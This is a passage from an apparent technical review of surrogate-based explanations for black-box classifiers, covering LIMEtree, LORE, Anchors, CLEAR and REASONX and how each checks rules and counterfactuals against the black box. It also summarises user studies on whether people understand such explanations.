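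Counterfactuals stay short but become more numerous. With eight segments, up to 255 altered pictures could have a different top class, and many of them hide more segments than necessary. In the running example, hiding all three segments flips the prediction, but hiding only the two dogs is enough. The additional counterfactuals make the tree easier to interpret only if a program picks out the ones the user cares about.

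The first manuscript of *LIMETREE* describes how users could add conditions to their questions. A user might ask why the picture is a golden retriever and not a Labrador retriever, given that segment 3 is hidden and despite segments 1 and 6 being visible. The program then searches only the combinations that meet those conditions. If the tree is complete, the search needs no further queries to the black box.

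Long rules are a bigger problem for tables than for images, because a program cannot show a table's rules as a picture. Some of these rules can be shortened because several conditions test the same column. For example, "sugar above 20 g", "sugar above 40 g" and "sugar at most 80 g" reduce to "sugar above 40 g and at most 80 g". But a path that tests ten different columns still needs ten conditions.

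Even a short rule does not show how much each condition contributes to the prediction. Sokol and Flach suggest an interface in which the user clicks on segments to hide or reveal them and sees how the prediction changes. The user can then ask a series of what-if questions instead of relying on one rule, but only a complete tree or the black box can guarantee correct answers.

### Removing unnecessary conditions

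Many conditions in a long rule may be unnecessary. In the exact three-leaf tree for the running example, one path gives the rule "if segment 1 is hidden and segment 2 is visible, it is a dog". The first condition is unnecessary because the prediction is "dog" whenever segment 2 is visible. The rule includes it only because the tree tests segment 1 first.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that a path can be longer than necessary by any amount, even in the smallest tree that represents a function. For example, if any one of eight segments is enough for "dog", the smallest tree tests them one after another. Its longest path to "dog" has eight conditions, of which only the last is necessary. Izza and colleagues also found unnecessary conditions in trees from textbooks and in trees that algorithms had optimised to be small.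 They warn that in medicine, such conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a fast way to remove unnecessary conditions from the rule given by a path in a decision tree. The method leaves out one condition and checks every path that ends in a different class. If each of those paths still conflicts with at least one remaining condition, the rule guarantees the same class without the omitted one. The time needed grows at most with the square of the tree's size. Repeating the check for each condition in turn produces a rule from which nothing more can be removed, though a different order might have produced a shorter one.

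Shortening rules works much better for classes than for probabilities. A rule may need almost all its conditions to determine a real network's output to several decimal places, but far fewer to determine the top class. A user could therefore label each leaf of a complete tree with its top class and shorten the rules for those labels.

The shortened rule always holds for the surrogate, but it is certain to hold for the black box only if the surrogate is exact on every combination the rule now covers. Shortening a rule makes it apply to more inputs, which can make an unfaithful tree's errors worse. For example, both leaves of the overwritten tree with one split are labelled "dog", so the check would remove every condition and leave the rule "it is always a dog", which is false for two of the eight pictures.

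Counterfactuals don't have a similar problem with unnecessary length. Izza and colleagues prove that every minimal set of features whose change can alter a tree's prediction corresponds to a path in the tree. A program can find these sets by comparing the input with each path to another class and noting where they conflict. In the three-leaf tree, the only path to "no dog" conflicts with the untouched picture on segments 1 and 2, so both have to change.

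### How accurate a tree has to be for its rules to hold

A set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. Real models often have only long sufficient reasons, so it can help to allow a few exceptions. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose approval is certain only if six facts stay fixed. If just income and debt ratio stay fixed, 2% of matching applicants are refused. Most people would probably find the rule with two conditions more useful, as long as the 2% exception rate is stated with it.

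Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, define such an approximate reason for a classifier f with on/off inputs. A set C of at most k features is a certificate for the input x, with error ε, if

Pr[ f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y agrees with x on C ] ≤ ε

Here y is a random input, with all inputs equally likely. They prove that the path through a sufficiently accurate surrogate tree is usually a certificate. If a tree of depth k gives the wrong class for at most a fraction εδ/2 of all inputs, then for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, the features tested on the path are a certificate with error ε.

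This can fail for an input x in two ways. The tree may misclassify x, which happens for at most εδ/2 of inputs and therefore at most δ/2. It may also classify x correctly but misclassify more than a share ε of the inputs in the same leaf. Leaves with that many errors can hold at most δ/2 of all inputs, since otherwise the tree's total error would be more than εδ/2. Together, the two kinds of failure affect at most δ of inputs.

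For certificates to have an error of 10% and hold for 90% of inputs, the tree may misclassify only 0.5% of inputs. Eight segments give 256 possible pictures, so the tree may misclassify only one of them.

The guarantee also covers only most inputs, which may not include the one the user asked about. Suppose the black box outputs "dog" only if all eight segments are visible. A tree that always outputs "no dog" is wrong about one picture in 256, or 0.4%, so it meets the requirement. But that picture is the original, whose prediction the user wanted explained.

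Blanc and colleagues' algorithm guards against this by testing each certificate before returning it. It draws random inputs that agree with x on the chosen features, sends them to the black box and counts how often the class changes. The number of queries needed is proportional to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of features. A user can apply the same test to a rule from any of the four surrogates, including one found by searching a linear model.

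Their algorithm also computes only the splits on the path that x follows, rather than the whole tree. At each step, it picks the feature that, once fixed, makes the black box least sensitive to random changes in the remaining features. A path of 20 splits takes 20 such choices, whereas a complete tree of that depth has more than a million leaves.

Blanc and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the resulting certificates for any black box with on/off inputs. The limit does not grow with the number of features, but it is far too loose to be useful. With ε and δ both at 0.1, it contains a factor of more than 10^50. The proof also assumes that all input combinations are equally likely, whereas LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original.

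### A guarantee for the explained input

The limit on relevance error that Koriche and colleagues prove holds for every input, including the one that the user asked about. It applies to anchored linear surrogates (those exact at the explained input) with at most k non-zero coefficients. Altered copies come from a distribution in which each feature keeps its original value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)). A larger σ therefore keeps the copies closer to the original. The result is

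relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

Fidelity error here is the surrogate's mean squared error over all copies. Relevance error, as before, covers only the copies that leave the surrogate's output unchanged, and compares the black box's output on them with its original prediction. If the relevance error is low, a user who sees no change in the surrogate's output can expect little change in the black box's output.

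Because the surrogate is anchored, its output equals the original prediction on every copy where that output is unchanged. The two kinds of error are therefore the same on these copies. The surrogate's output is certain to be unchanged if all k of its features keep their values, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k. Copies with unchanged output make up at least this share of the total, so their average error is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the overall error.

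With five coefficients, the relevance error is at most 32 times the fidelity error at σ = 0, where all combinations are equally likely. This factor falls to about 4.8 at σ = 1, 1.9 at σ = 2 and 1.3 at σ = 3. If the fidelity error is 0.01, the relevance error is therefore at most 0.32 at σ = 0 and about 0.048 at σ = 1.

In the running example, the anchored linear surrogate that uses segments 1 and 2 has a fidelity error of 0.053 when all rows have equal weight. The intercept never changes, so only the two segments count, and the factor is 2² = 4. The relevance error is therefore at most 0.21. Its actual value is 0, because the black box always outputs 0.9 when both dogs are visible. Koriche and colleagues stress that a low fidelity error ensures a low relevance error, but a surrogate with a high fidelity error may still identify a good reason.

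The result also applies to an overwritten tree, but not to LIME's surrogate, which usually does not match the explained prediction. For the tree, the same proof works for the leaf that contains the explained input. That leaf's value is the original prediction, and if its path has k tests, the leaf holds a share 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k of the copies. When all combinations are equally likely, the mean squared error within the leaf is therefore at most 2^k times that of the whole tree.

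Besides correcting a tree's output for individual pictures, overwriting can reveal that the tree has too few leaves. In the example where the black box outputs "dog" only for the untouched picture, the tree that always outputs "no dog" has a low average error even though it is wrong about the picture being explained. Overwriting would change its single leaf to "dog". The tree would then be wrong about 255 of the 256 pictures, which would show immediately that one leaf is not enough.

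For deep trees, the factor of 2^k makes the limit useless. With a path of nine tests, even an overall error of 0.002 would allow a squared error of 1 within the leaf, the largest possible for probabilities. A user who has queried every combination doesn't need the limit. To find out how often segments 7 and 8 are enough for "tennis ball", the user can count how many of the 64 recorded outputs with both segments visible have "tennis ball" on top. With 100 words instead of eight segments, the user would have to estimate that share from a random sample of texts that keep the chosen words.

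## Rules and counterfactuals for tabular data

On/off features work poorly for tabular data because a 0 can stand for many values. The user can avoid them by fitting the surrogate tree to the original columns, so its splits are conditions such as "income is at most 900" or "job is clerk".

A numerical column can take far too many values to list, so the user can't test every input, and no tree comes with a guarantee of full fidelity. The user has to check each rule or counterfactual against the black box. Checking a counterfactual about one loan applicant takes one query. A rule covers every applicant who meets its conditions, so queries can estimate how often it holds but can rarely prove it, although a single exception disproves it. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) likewise describes counterfactuals as relatively easy to find and rules as much harder.

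### LORE

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduced LORE, which explains yes-or-no decisions about rows of a table. It has four steps:

1. Search for about 1,000 altered records close to the explained one, half with the same decision and half with the opposite one.
2. Grow a decision tree on these records, using the black box's decisions as labels.
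3. Follow the explained record down the tree. The conditions on its path form the factual rule.
4. Go through the leaves with the opposite decision and count how many conditions on each path the record fails. The paths with the fewest failures become the counterfactual rules.

The search in the first step is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates over several generations. It starts with identical copies of the explained record, x. In each of ten generations it swaps values between pairs of records, replaces some values with random ones and favours the records with the highest scores. For neighbours with the same decision, the score of a record z is

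score(z) = 1[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − 1[z = x]

Each bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. A record at a distance of 0.1 scores 1.9 if it gets the same decision as x and 0.9 if it doesn't. An unaltered copy of x scores 1. A second run gives higher scores to records with the opposite decision, so the tree has examples of both decisions even if nearly everyone similar to the applicant is refused.

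In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, deny". Of the four paths that end in "grant", two require only one change to the clerk's record, either an income above 900 or a different job. The other two require two changes, such as being over 25 and earning more than 1,500, so LORE drops them. It then turns each remaining rule into a concrete record by changing the failed value as little as possible. For the income rule, it raises the clerk's income to slightly more than 900.

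### How often LORE's statements are right

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on census data, credit applications and scores for the risk of reoffending, with random forests, neural networks and support vector machines as the black boxes. They measured agreement between the tree and the black box on five sets of records. The table gives the averages for LORE and for trees grown on the 100 real records closest to the record being explained.

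| Records on which the tree and the black box are compared | LORE | 100 closest records |
|---|---|---|
| Those used to grow the tree | 0.993 | 0.855 |
| Those covered by the factual rule | 0.959 | 0.894 |
| Those covered by the counterfactual rules | 0.756 | 0.583 |
| The explained record | 0.962 | 0.924 |
| The counterfactual records | 0.588 | 0.349 |

The top three rows are F1 scores, which reach 1 when every decision matches. The other two are rates of agreement.

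The tree matches the black box almost perfectly on the records used to grow it, but the black box gave a different decision from the one the tree predicted for 41% of counterfactuals. A likely reason is that LORE places its counterfactuals just past a threshold in the tree. That threshold is an estimate of where the decision changes between the closest neighbours on either side, and a small error can leave the counterfactual on the wrong side of the black box's boundary. The genetic search does help, since trees grown on the closest real records did much worse.

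LORE's tree matched the black box's class for the explained record more often than LIME did in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box. The largest gap was for a random forest on the reoffending data, where LORE matched 94% of the time and LIME 83%. LIME did better for a neural network on the census data, with 99.8% against LORE's 91.8%. These percentages measure only whether the classes matched, not how close LIME's numerical output was to the black box's.

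### Anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin followed LIME with Anchors, which looks for a rule without fitting a surrogate. It adds conditions one at a time and queries the black box on altered inputs that meet them, until the black box makes the original prediction for enough of them. The rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting its conditions that get the original prediction, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet its conditions. White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, give an example for census data. If someone has never married and is under 28, the model predicts an income below $50,000, with a precision of 97% and a coverage of 15%.

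With the required precision set at 95%, Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE's rules were about as precise as those from Anchors and covered more people. LORE's rules also varied less across ten repetitions of each explanation. For neural networks and support vector machines, the features in the rules overlapped by an average of 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors, where 1 means the rules used the same features every time.

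Anchors requires the user to divide numerical columns into ranges beforehand, and it gives no counterfactuals. However, it estimates each rule's precision from the black box's predictions, so an unfaithful surrogate cannot distort the estimate. LORE users can get the same protection by separately testing the rule against the black box.

### What to do when a counterfactual fails

For the 22-year-old clerk, LORE's counterfactual is an income just above 900. To check it, the lender copies the clerk's record, changes only the income, from 800 to 901, and sends the copy to the black box. If the black box grants the loan, the counterfactual is true and the lender can give the clerk that explanation.

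If the black box still refuses the loan, the lender should discard the counterfactual, however high the tree's average fidelity is. One remedy is to keep raising the income, say to 910, 920 and so on, until the decision changes. If this first happens at 1,040, the lender has used 14 more queries and can tell the clerk, without relying on the tree, that the model would grant the loan at an income of 1,040 with everything else unchanged.

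The lender can also repair the tree by regrowing it with the queried records added to the neighbourhood, which should move the income threshold. The lender then needs to test the new tree on other records, because it was fitted to these.

If no realistic income is enough, the lender can test a different job, the other change in LORE's output, or change two columns at once. If neither works, the lender can report only that it found no counterfactual within the limits of its search.

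The lender must test the rule differently, for example by drawing 1,000 records of clerks aged 25 or under with incomes of at most 900 and counting the refusals. If the black box refuses 970 of them, the lender can present the rule with an exception rate of about 3%. This rate depends on how the lender draws the records. Real applicants may cluster around certain incomes, whereas a uniform draw gives every income the same weight.

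### Changes that people can make

A counterfactual can be true of the black box and still be useless. In one of Guidotti and colleagues' examples, a defendant would no longer be classed as high-risk if they were over 40 or of a different race. *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) describes the later version of LORE, which lets the user forbid such changes by fixing a column or allowing its value to change in only one direction. The method discards counterfactual rules that break these conditions. The right conditions depend on the user, since a defendant can't act on a counterfactual about race, but a judge checking the system for bias may want to see it.

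To reduce the effect of randomness in the search, the 2022 version also generates several neighbourhoods, grows a tree on each and merges the trees into one, from which it reads the rules. Chance differences between the neighbourhoods should partly cancel out. This version also handles more than two classes, as well as images and text.

Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025), in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, point out that merging trees and running genetic searches can take a lot of computation and give results that are sensitive to the settings. They also argue that surrogates capture a model's average behaviour but often miss small changes that flip the class, which is consistent with LORE's low score on counterfactual records.

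RaMiCo uses no surrogate. It pairs real records from different classes, copies one value at a time from one record to the other and keeps the substitutions that change the black box's decision. It then averages similar substitutions into a rule. In the paper's example, the decision changes for three people when their ages go from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33, so the rule is that raising age from about 30 to about 35 changes the class. RaMiCo checks each substitution against the black box but doesn't check the averaged rule. The 32-year-old's decision is known to change at 38, but 35 might not be enough.

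### Why one class and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Tim Miller's 2017 review of research on how people explain things, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Explaining the difference between the two is generally easier than explaining the fact completely.

van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, build a surrogate for this type of question. To explain why a model chose class A and not class B, they sample records around the explained one and label each as B or not B according to the model. They fit a tree to these labels, giving closer records more weight. Then they find the leaf that contains the explained record and the nearest leaf for B, measured by the number of splits between them. After removing the conditions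 that both paths share, they present what remains of the path to B as the explanation. In the clerk's tree, the nearest "grant" leaf is on the other side of the income split, so the whole answer would be "because the income is not above 900".

The nearest leaf may contain few records or classify them poorly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest a search that favours more accurate leaves, which would make explanations longer, but they did not test it. The method also gives different answers to "why A and not B?" and "why B and not A?", because it trains the tree to recognise whichever class is the foil.

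The trees were tested on three small datasets, with four types of model for each. The explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, and the trees' average F1 score against the models on held-out records was 0.93. For three of the four models of diabetes data, the method sometimes found no difference to report. The F1 score measures how well the whole tree matches the model, and the tests did not check whether the changes named in an explanation would make the model choose the alternative outcome.

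Their published example shows why such a check matters. When asked why a flower is an Iris setosa and not an Iris versicolor, the system answers that a versicolor would have a petal width of at most 0.8 cm and a sepal width above 3.3 cm. This is backwards, because setosa has the narrower petals. The mistake may be only in the printed dialogue, but a query with those measurements would probably have exposed it.

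### CLEAR: testing a surrogate by its counterfactuals

White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, uses a regression as the surrogate. It measures fidelity by comparing the point where the regression predicts a change of class with the point where the black box changes its decision.

1. Change one feature of the explained record in regular steps, with the others fixed, and query the black box until the class flips. Do the same for every feature.
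2. Generate 50,000 artificial records and choose about 200 near the explained one, balanced so that they cover the region up to and just beyond the decision boundary.
3. Fit a regression to the black box's outputs on these records. It may include squares and products of features, and it must give the correct output for the explained record.
4. Solve the regression for the value of each feature at which it predicts the flip.
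5. Subtract the predicted change from the actual one. The size of the difference is the fidelity error.

A neural network gave one patient, whose glucose level was 0.537 on a standardised scale, a 0.69 probability of diabetes. The regression predicted that the diagnosis would change if glucose fell by 0.512, but the network required a fall of 0.557, an error of 0.045. For another patient, the regression predicted that the classification would change to healthy at a glucose level of −0.72, but the network changed its answer only at −1.08.

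White and Garcez count a counterfactual as faithful if its error is below 0.25. They compared CLEAR with LIME's sampling and regression on 100 records from each of five datasets. They ran LIME on the original numbers instead of ranges and tried several kernel widths.

| Share of faithful counterfactuals | Census income | Iris | Diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
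| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, with the actual counterfactuals added to the fit | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

The middle row is the fairer comparison because, in the bottom row, CLEAR adds the flips found in the first step to the data, with ten times the weight of other records, and is tested on those same flips. LIME was not designed to predict where a decision changes, so its low scores do not mean that its coefficients are useless for other purposes.

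The experiments also show that a surrogate can fit well overall and still produce many unfaithful counterfactuals. On the credit data, LIME's regressions had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and assigned the right class to over 94% of the explained records, but only 12% of their counterfactuals were faithful. One version of CLEAR reached an average adjusted R² of 0.97 on the census data, with 59% of its counterfactuals faithful.

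CLEAR fits a regression even after it has found the true flips by querying the black box, because White and Garcez argue that a counterfactual alone is not a satisfactory explanation. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a man who earns $32,000 and tells him it would have accepted him at $35,000. He still doesn't know how much each feature contributed to his score, or whether his years of employment matter only at low salaries. A regression can show both. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) makes the same argument and presents CLEAR as a model for explanations because it combines an equation, counterfactuals and a measure of fidelity.

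CLEAR can need long equations to produce faithful counterfactuals. On the census data, 35% were faithful when equations were limited to eight terms and 80% when the limit was 14 terms. Explaining 100 records took 40 to 80 minutes. CLEAR's search also changes only one feature at a time, so it misses counterfactuals that require a combination of changes.

### REASONX: adding conditions to the question

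State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, combine a decision tree with a solver for linear inequalities. The tree can be the model itself, a global surrogate or a local one. REASONX turns each path into a list of inequalities, adds the user's own conditions and finds the paths on which all of them can hold together. Users can ask, for example:

- Which rule led to this decision?
- What would change it if age stays the same and education cannot decrease?
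- What is the smallest such change?
- What would change the decision for anyone aged 19 or under?
- Which changes would work under both the old model and the retrained one?

In one demonstration, a tree predicts that a 19-year-old man earns at most $50,000 a year. The rule behind the prediction requires capital gains of at most 5,119, an education level of at most 12.5 and an age of at most 30.5. With his age held fixed, the smallest change that flips the prediction is raising his capital gains from 0 to 5,119.01. This counterfactual needs no further check because the tree is itself the model being explained.

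If the tree is a surrogate, REASONX estimates the fidelity of each contrastive rule (one that leads to the other class). It draws 10,000 points uniformly from the region defined by the rule and any conditions the user has added, then queries the black box on them. The rule's fidelity is the share of points that the black box assigns to the class the rule predicts. If the rule describes a single record, one query is enough.

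To sample from the region, REASONX needs limits on every numerical column and a fixed value for every other column. Otherwise it reports the fidelity as unavailable, though the user can often fix this by adding conditions. Uniform sampling also ignores the relationships between columns, so the result may differ from the rule's fidelity for real people. A rule can also be right for 99% of its region but wrong at the edge, where the smallest change lies, so the record with that change still needs its own query.

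State and colleagues tested local surrogate trees with at most three levels on five datasets, explaining 100 predictions by a boosted-tree model in each.

| Dataset | Fidelity of the local tree | Cases with a contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.946 | 100% |
| South German credit | 0.952 | 65% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.874 | 100% |
| Credit card default | 0.994 | 96% |
| Australian credit | 0.991 | 80% |

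On the South German data, the trees were faithful but offered no contrastive rule in about a third of cases. State and colleagues attribute such failures to neighbourhoods too narrow to reach the decision boundary. Their sampler varied only numerical columns, which make up 3 of the dataset's 20. LORE is meant to prevent this problem by searching for neighbours with the opposite decision.

They also compared REASONX with other methods on the census data, this time using global surrogate trees. Its rules had 96% to 99% precision and 51% to 69% coverage, while those from Anchors had 89% to 93% precision and 17% to 23% coverage. Anchors gave a rule for everybody, but REASONX gave none for 8% to 30% of the people because the tree was wrong or not confident enough about them. The averages for REASONX therefore leave out these harder cases.

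REASONX's counterfactuals were also much closer to the original records than those of DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals without a surrogate. With no added conditions, the average distance was at most 0.065 for REASONX and at least 0.82 for DiCE. But State and colleagues do not report how many of REASONX's counterfactuals changed the black box's prediction in this comparison. If a surrogate's boundary were slightly too close to the record, its counterfactuals would be nearer but would fail to change that prediction.

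Another of their demonstrations shows how narrowly a checked counterfactual can apply. They trained two trees on different halves of the census data to imitate a model before and after retraining. For one person, the earlier tree's contrastive rules covered capital gains between 5,095.5 and 5,316.5 and those above 7,055.5, but not those in between, so someone who aimed for 5,200 and reached 6,000 would have overshot the first range. In the later tree, that range started at 5,119, so a gain of 5,100 would have changed the prediction before retraining but not after it.

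## How well people use these explanations

Even a surrogate that matches the black box exactly can mislead someone who misreads it. Researchers test what people learn from an explanation by asking them to predict the black box's behavior. In a forward test, participants predict its output for given inputs. In a counterfactual test, they predict how changing an input would affect the output, or look for a change that would alter it.

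### The LIMEtree pilot

In the journal version of *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach report testing their trees on eight people. Six had a background in machine learning, and three were familiar with explainable AI. Participants saw a picture divided into three segments with a different object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. Explaining two classes for each object took six LIME charts or one tree. They used both methods in random order, without knowing which was which, and could take a short tutorial on reading the tree.

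For each method, participants answered six questions about how one object affects the black box's confidence in another, such as whether the presence of the cat raises, lowers or does not affect its confidence that there is a dog. Sokol and Flach worded the questions to favour neither method. They had also asked similar questions before showing any explanation. Those answers overlapped very little with the later ones, so participants seem to have used the explanations.

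Participants answered 25% more questions correctly with the tree. But all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use and rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand difficult or very difficult.

Eight people answering six questions give only 48 answers per method. Sokol and Flach don't specify whether 25% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The tree led to 12 more correct answers if it is in points, but the gain could be as small as six, from 24 to 30, if it is relative. Even if seven of the eight people did better with the tree and one did worse, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 7% of the time. The difficulty ratings are more convincing because they were unanimous.

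Sokol and Flach suggest that participants misread LIME's charts and were overconfident. Participants may instead have read the charts correctly while the coefficients were wrong about the black box, and the pilot cannot show which happened. A tree for three segments has at most eight leaves, so the result is a poor guide to how people would cope with 256 leaves. In response to the difficulty ratings, Sokol and Flach say that software could extract the explanations, but readers would then see something the pilot did not test. Sokol and Flach plan larger studies.

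### Early evidence on LIME and Anchors

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reported the first prediction tests designed to isolate the effect of the explanation. Thirty-two undergraduates gave 2,166 answers about models that classified film reviews or predicted incomes from census data. Participants predicted the models' outputs without explanations, then repeated the predictions with explanations. In the forward test, the explained examples differed from the test inputs, because a LIME explanation includes the surrogate's output and would give the answer away. The black box was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not do well just by guessing the true label.

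Besides LIME and Anchors, the researchers tested prototypes (similar known cases), a series of small edits leading across the decision boundary, and a composite of all four. Without explanations, participants were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census data. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations, first by type of data and then by type of test.

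| Explanation | Reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Edits across the boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 8 to 13 points. Only LIME's gain on census data and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test were statistically significant, and with 20 comparisons, one or both could be due to chance.

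The composite is the closest test of whether a wider choice of explanations helps. On census data, participants improved by 0.3 points with the composite and by 11.3 with LIME alone. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the extra explanations did harm, but there is no sign that they helped. Participants still rated the composite among the best. Their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly, which is a reason not to judge explanations by whether people like them.

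### Reading more than the explanation contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ruled out poor fidelity as a cause of mistakes by explaining models that were already simple, a logistic regression and a decision tree. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw four explanations of a predicted disease risk: the model itself, a chart of feature importance, a counterfactual, and a plot of how the prediction changes as two features vary.

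For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The explanation contained enough information to judge only one of the statements. On that statement, 85% answered correctly with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. On the other, where the right answer was "impossible to infer", only 39% were correct with the counterfactual and significantly fewer with the other three.

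The importance chart did not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, but many participants used it to judge whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. People also tended to assume that the most important features were the ones that changed in a counterfactual or the one at the top of a tree. However, in the exact three-leaf tree for the two dogs, the top segment has the lower Gini importance.

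With the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell. Some of this may come from general knowledge, since most people have heard that a high body mass index is linked to diabetes. People might read less into an explanation of features they know nothing about.

Offering more types of explanation may not correct earlier misunderstandings. In interviews described in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants who were given the appropriate explanation did not reliably change their interpretation of the original one.

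### Trees and weights at equal fidelity

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared a tree with a linear model while holding fidelity constant. Their 340 participants predicted the output of a neural network that classified either wines by quality or mushrooms by edibility, using six features. One group saw a tree, another saw the weights of a linear model, and a third saw a mixture of the two. The surrogates were global, and each agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown. In some trials the explanation was hidden, so participants had to rely on memory. The table gives the main significant differences between trees and weights.

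| Task | Data | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output, explanation hidden | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change one feature to flip the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the tree's advantage on mushrooms partly to stronger non-linear relationships in those data. The weights were easier to remember than the trees. Two-level and three-level trees gave similar results. People who saw a mixture of trees and weights predicted no better with an explanation visible than with it hidden.

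The third row may reflect a problem with thresholds. People who had seen the tree made smaller changes, probably because they remembered its exact thresholds and stopped just past them. But the network's decision may change at a different value, which is also a likely reason many of LORE's counterfactuals fail.

These results also allow a rough estimate of how often people misread each surrogate. Suppose that participants relied only on the explanation and read it correctly a share r of the time, regardless of whether the surrogate was right. With two classes, misreading a wrong surrogate gives the right answer, so

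accuracy = 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r)

On the mushroom data, r is about 0.86 for the tree and 0.70 for the weights. If the surrogate were perfectly faithful, accuracy would equal r. That would be a gain of about seven points for the tree and four for the weights, because better fidelity helps less when people misread the explanation more often.

### More accurate explanations

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, directly tested the effect of an explanation's accuracy. They showed 200 people line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap was meant to highlight that stretch, but for three of the four groups it was partly in the wrong place. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more.

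| Overlap between the heatmap and the correct stretch | Average accuracy | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Reducing the overlap from 100% to 70% lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, since the confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7.

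Even with a fully correct heatmap, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the charts right, and many of the others did little better than chance. At 55% overlap, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full overlap. This is good evidence that heatmap accuracy matters but is not enough. Overlap measures a heatmap's position, so 70% overlap is not equivalent to a surrogate with an R² of 0.7.

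### Counterfactuals and better decisions

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with help from an AI. Each participant received either feature importance scores, a counterfactual with exact values, a counterfactual with ranges of values, or no explanation. They then predicted the AI's estimates for other houses without seeing an explanation, and no group did significantly better than any other.

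When the AI's prediction was visible, people who had seen ranges estimated true prices better than those with no explanation. When they had full information about the house, they also let the AI decide more often. Röber and colleagues treat the better estimates as a sign that people understood the model. But participants' own estimates tended to be less accurate than the AI's, so simply trusting it more would also have brought people closer to the true price.

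In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people each decided on eight loan applications. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than other explanations, but counterfactuals made their decisions more accurate overall and made them rely more on the AI when it was correct. These effects are useful for a loan officer, but they do not show that participants could predict what the AI would do with another applicant.

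### Testing an explanation by prediction

Anyone who can query the black box can test an explanation on the people who will use it:

1. Write down the questions they need to answer. A loan applicant might need to know whether an income of 950 would be enough, while an auditor might need to predict decisions about many applicants.
2. Ask them to predict the black box's answers without an explanation.
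3. Give them the explanation and ask again, making sure that it does not simply contain the answers.
4. Query the black box and score both sets of predictions.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) evaluates explanations of a question-answering model with the same comparison of predictions before and after an explanation. People may also improve through practice, so a useful control is a separate group that answers twice without an explanation. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points.

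Whether an explanation passes a test can depend on the questions asked. For the picture with two dogs, the linear model would pass if the questions were about classes but fail if they were about probabilities, while the three-leaf tree would pass in both cases.

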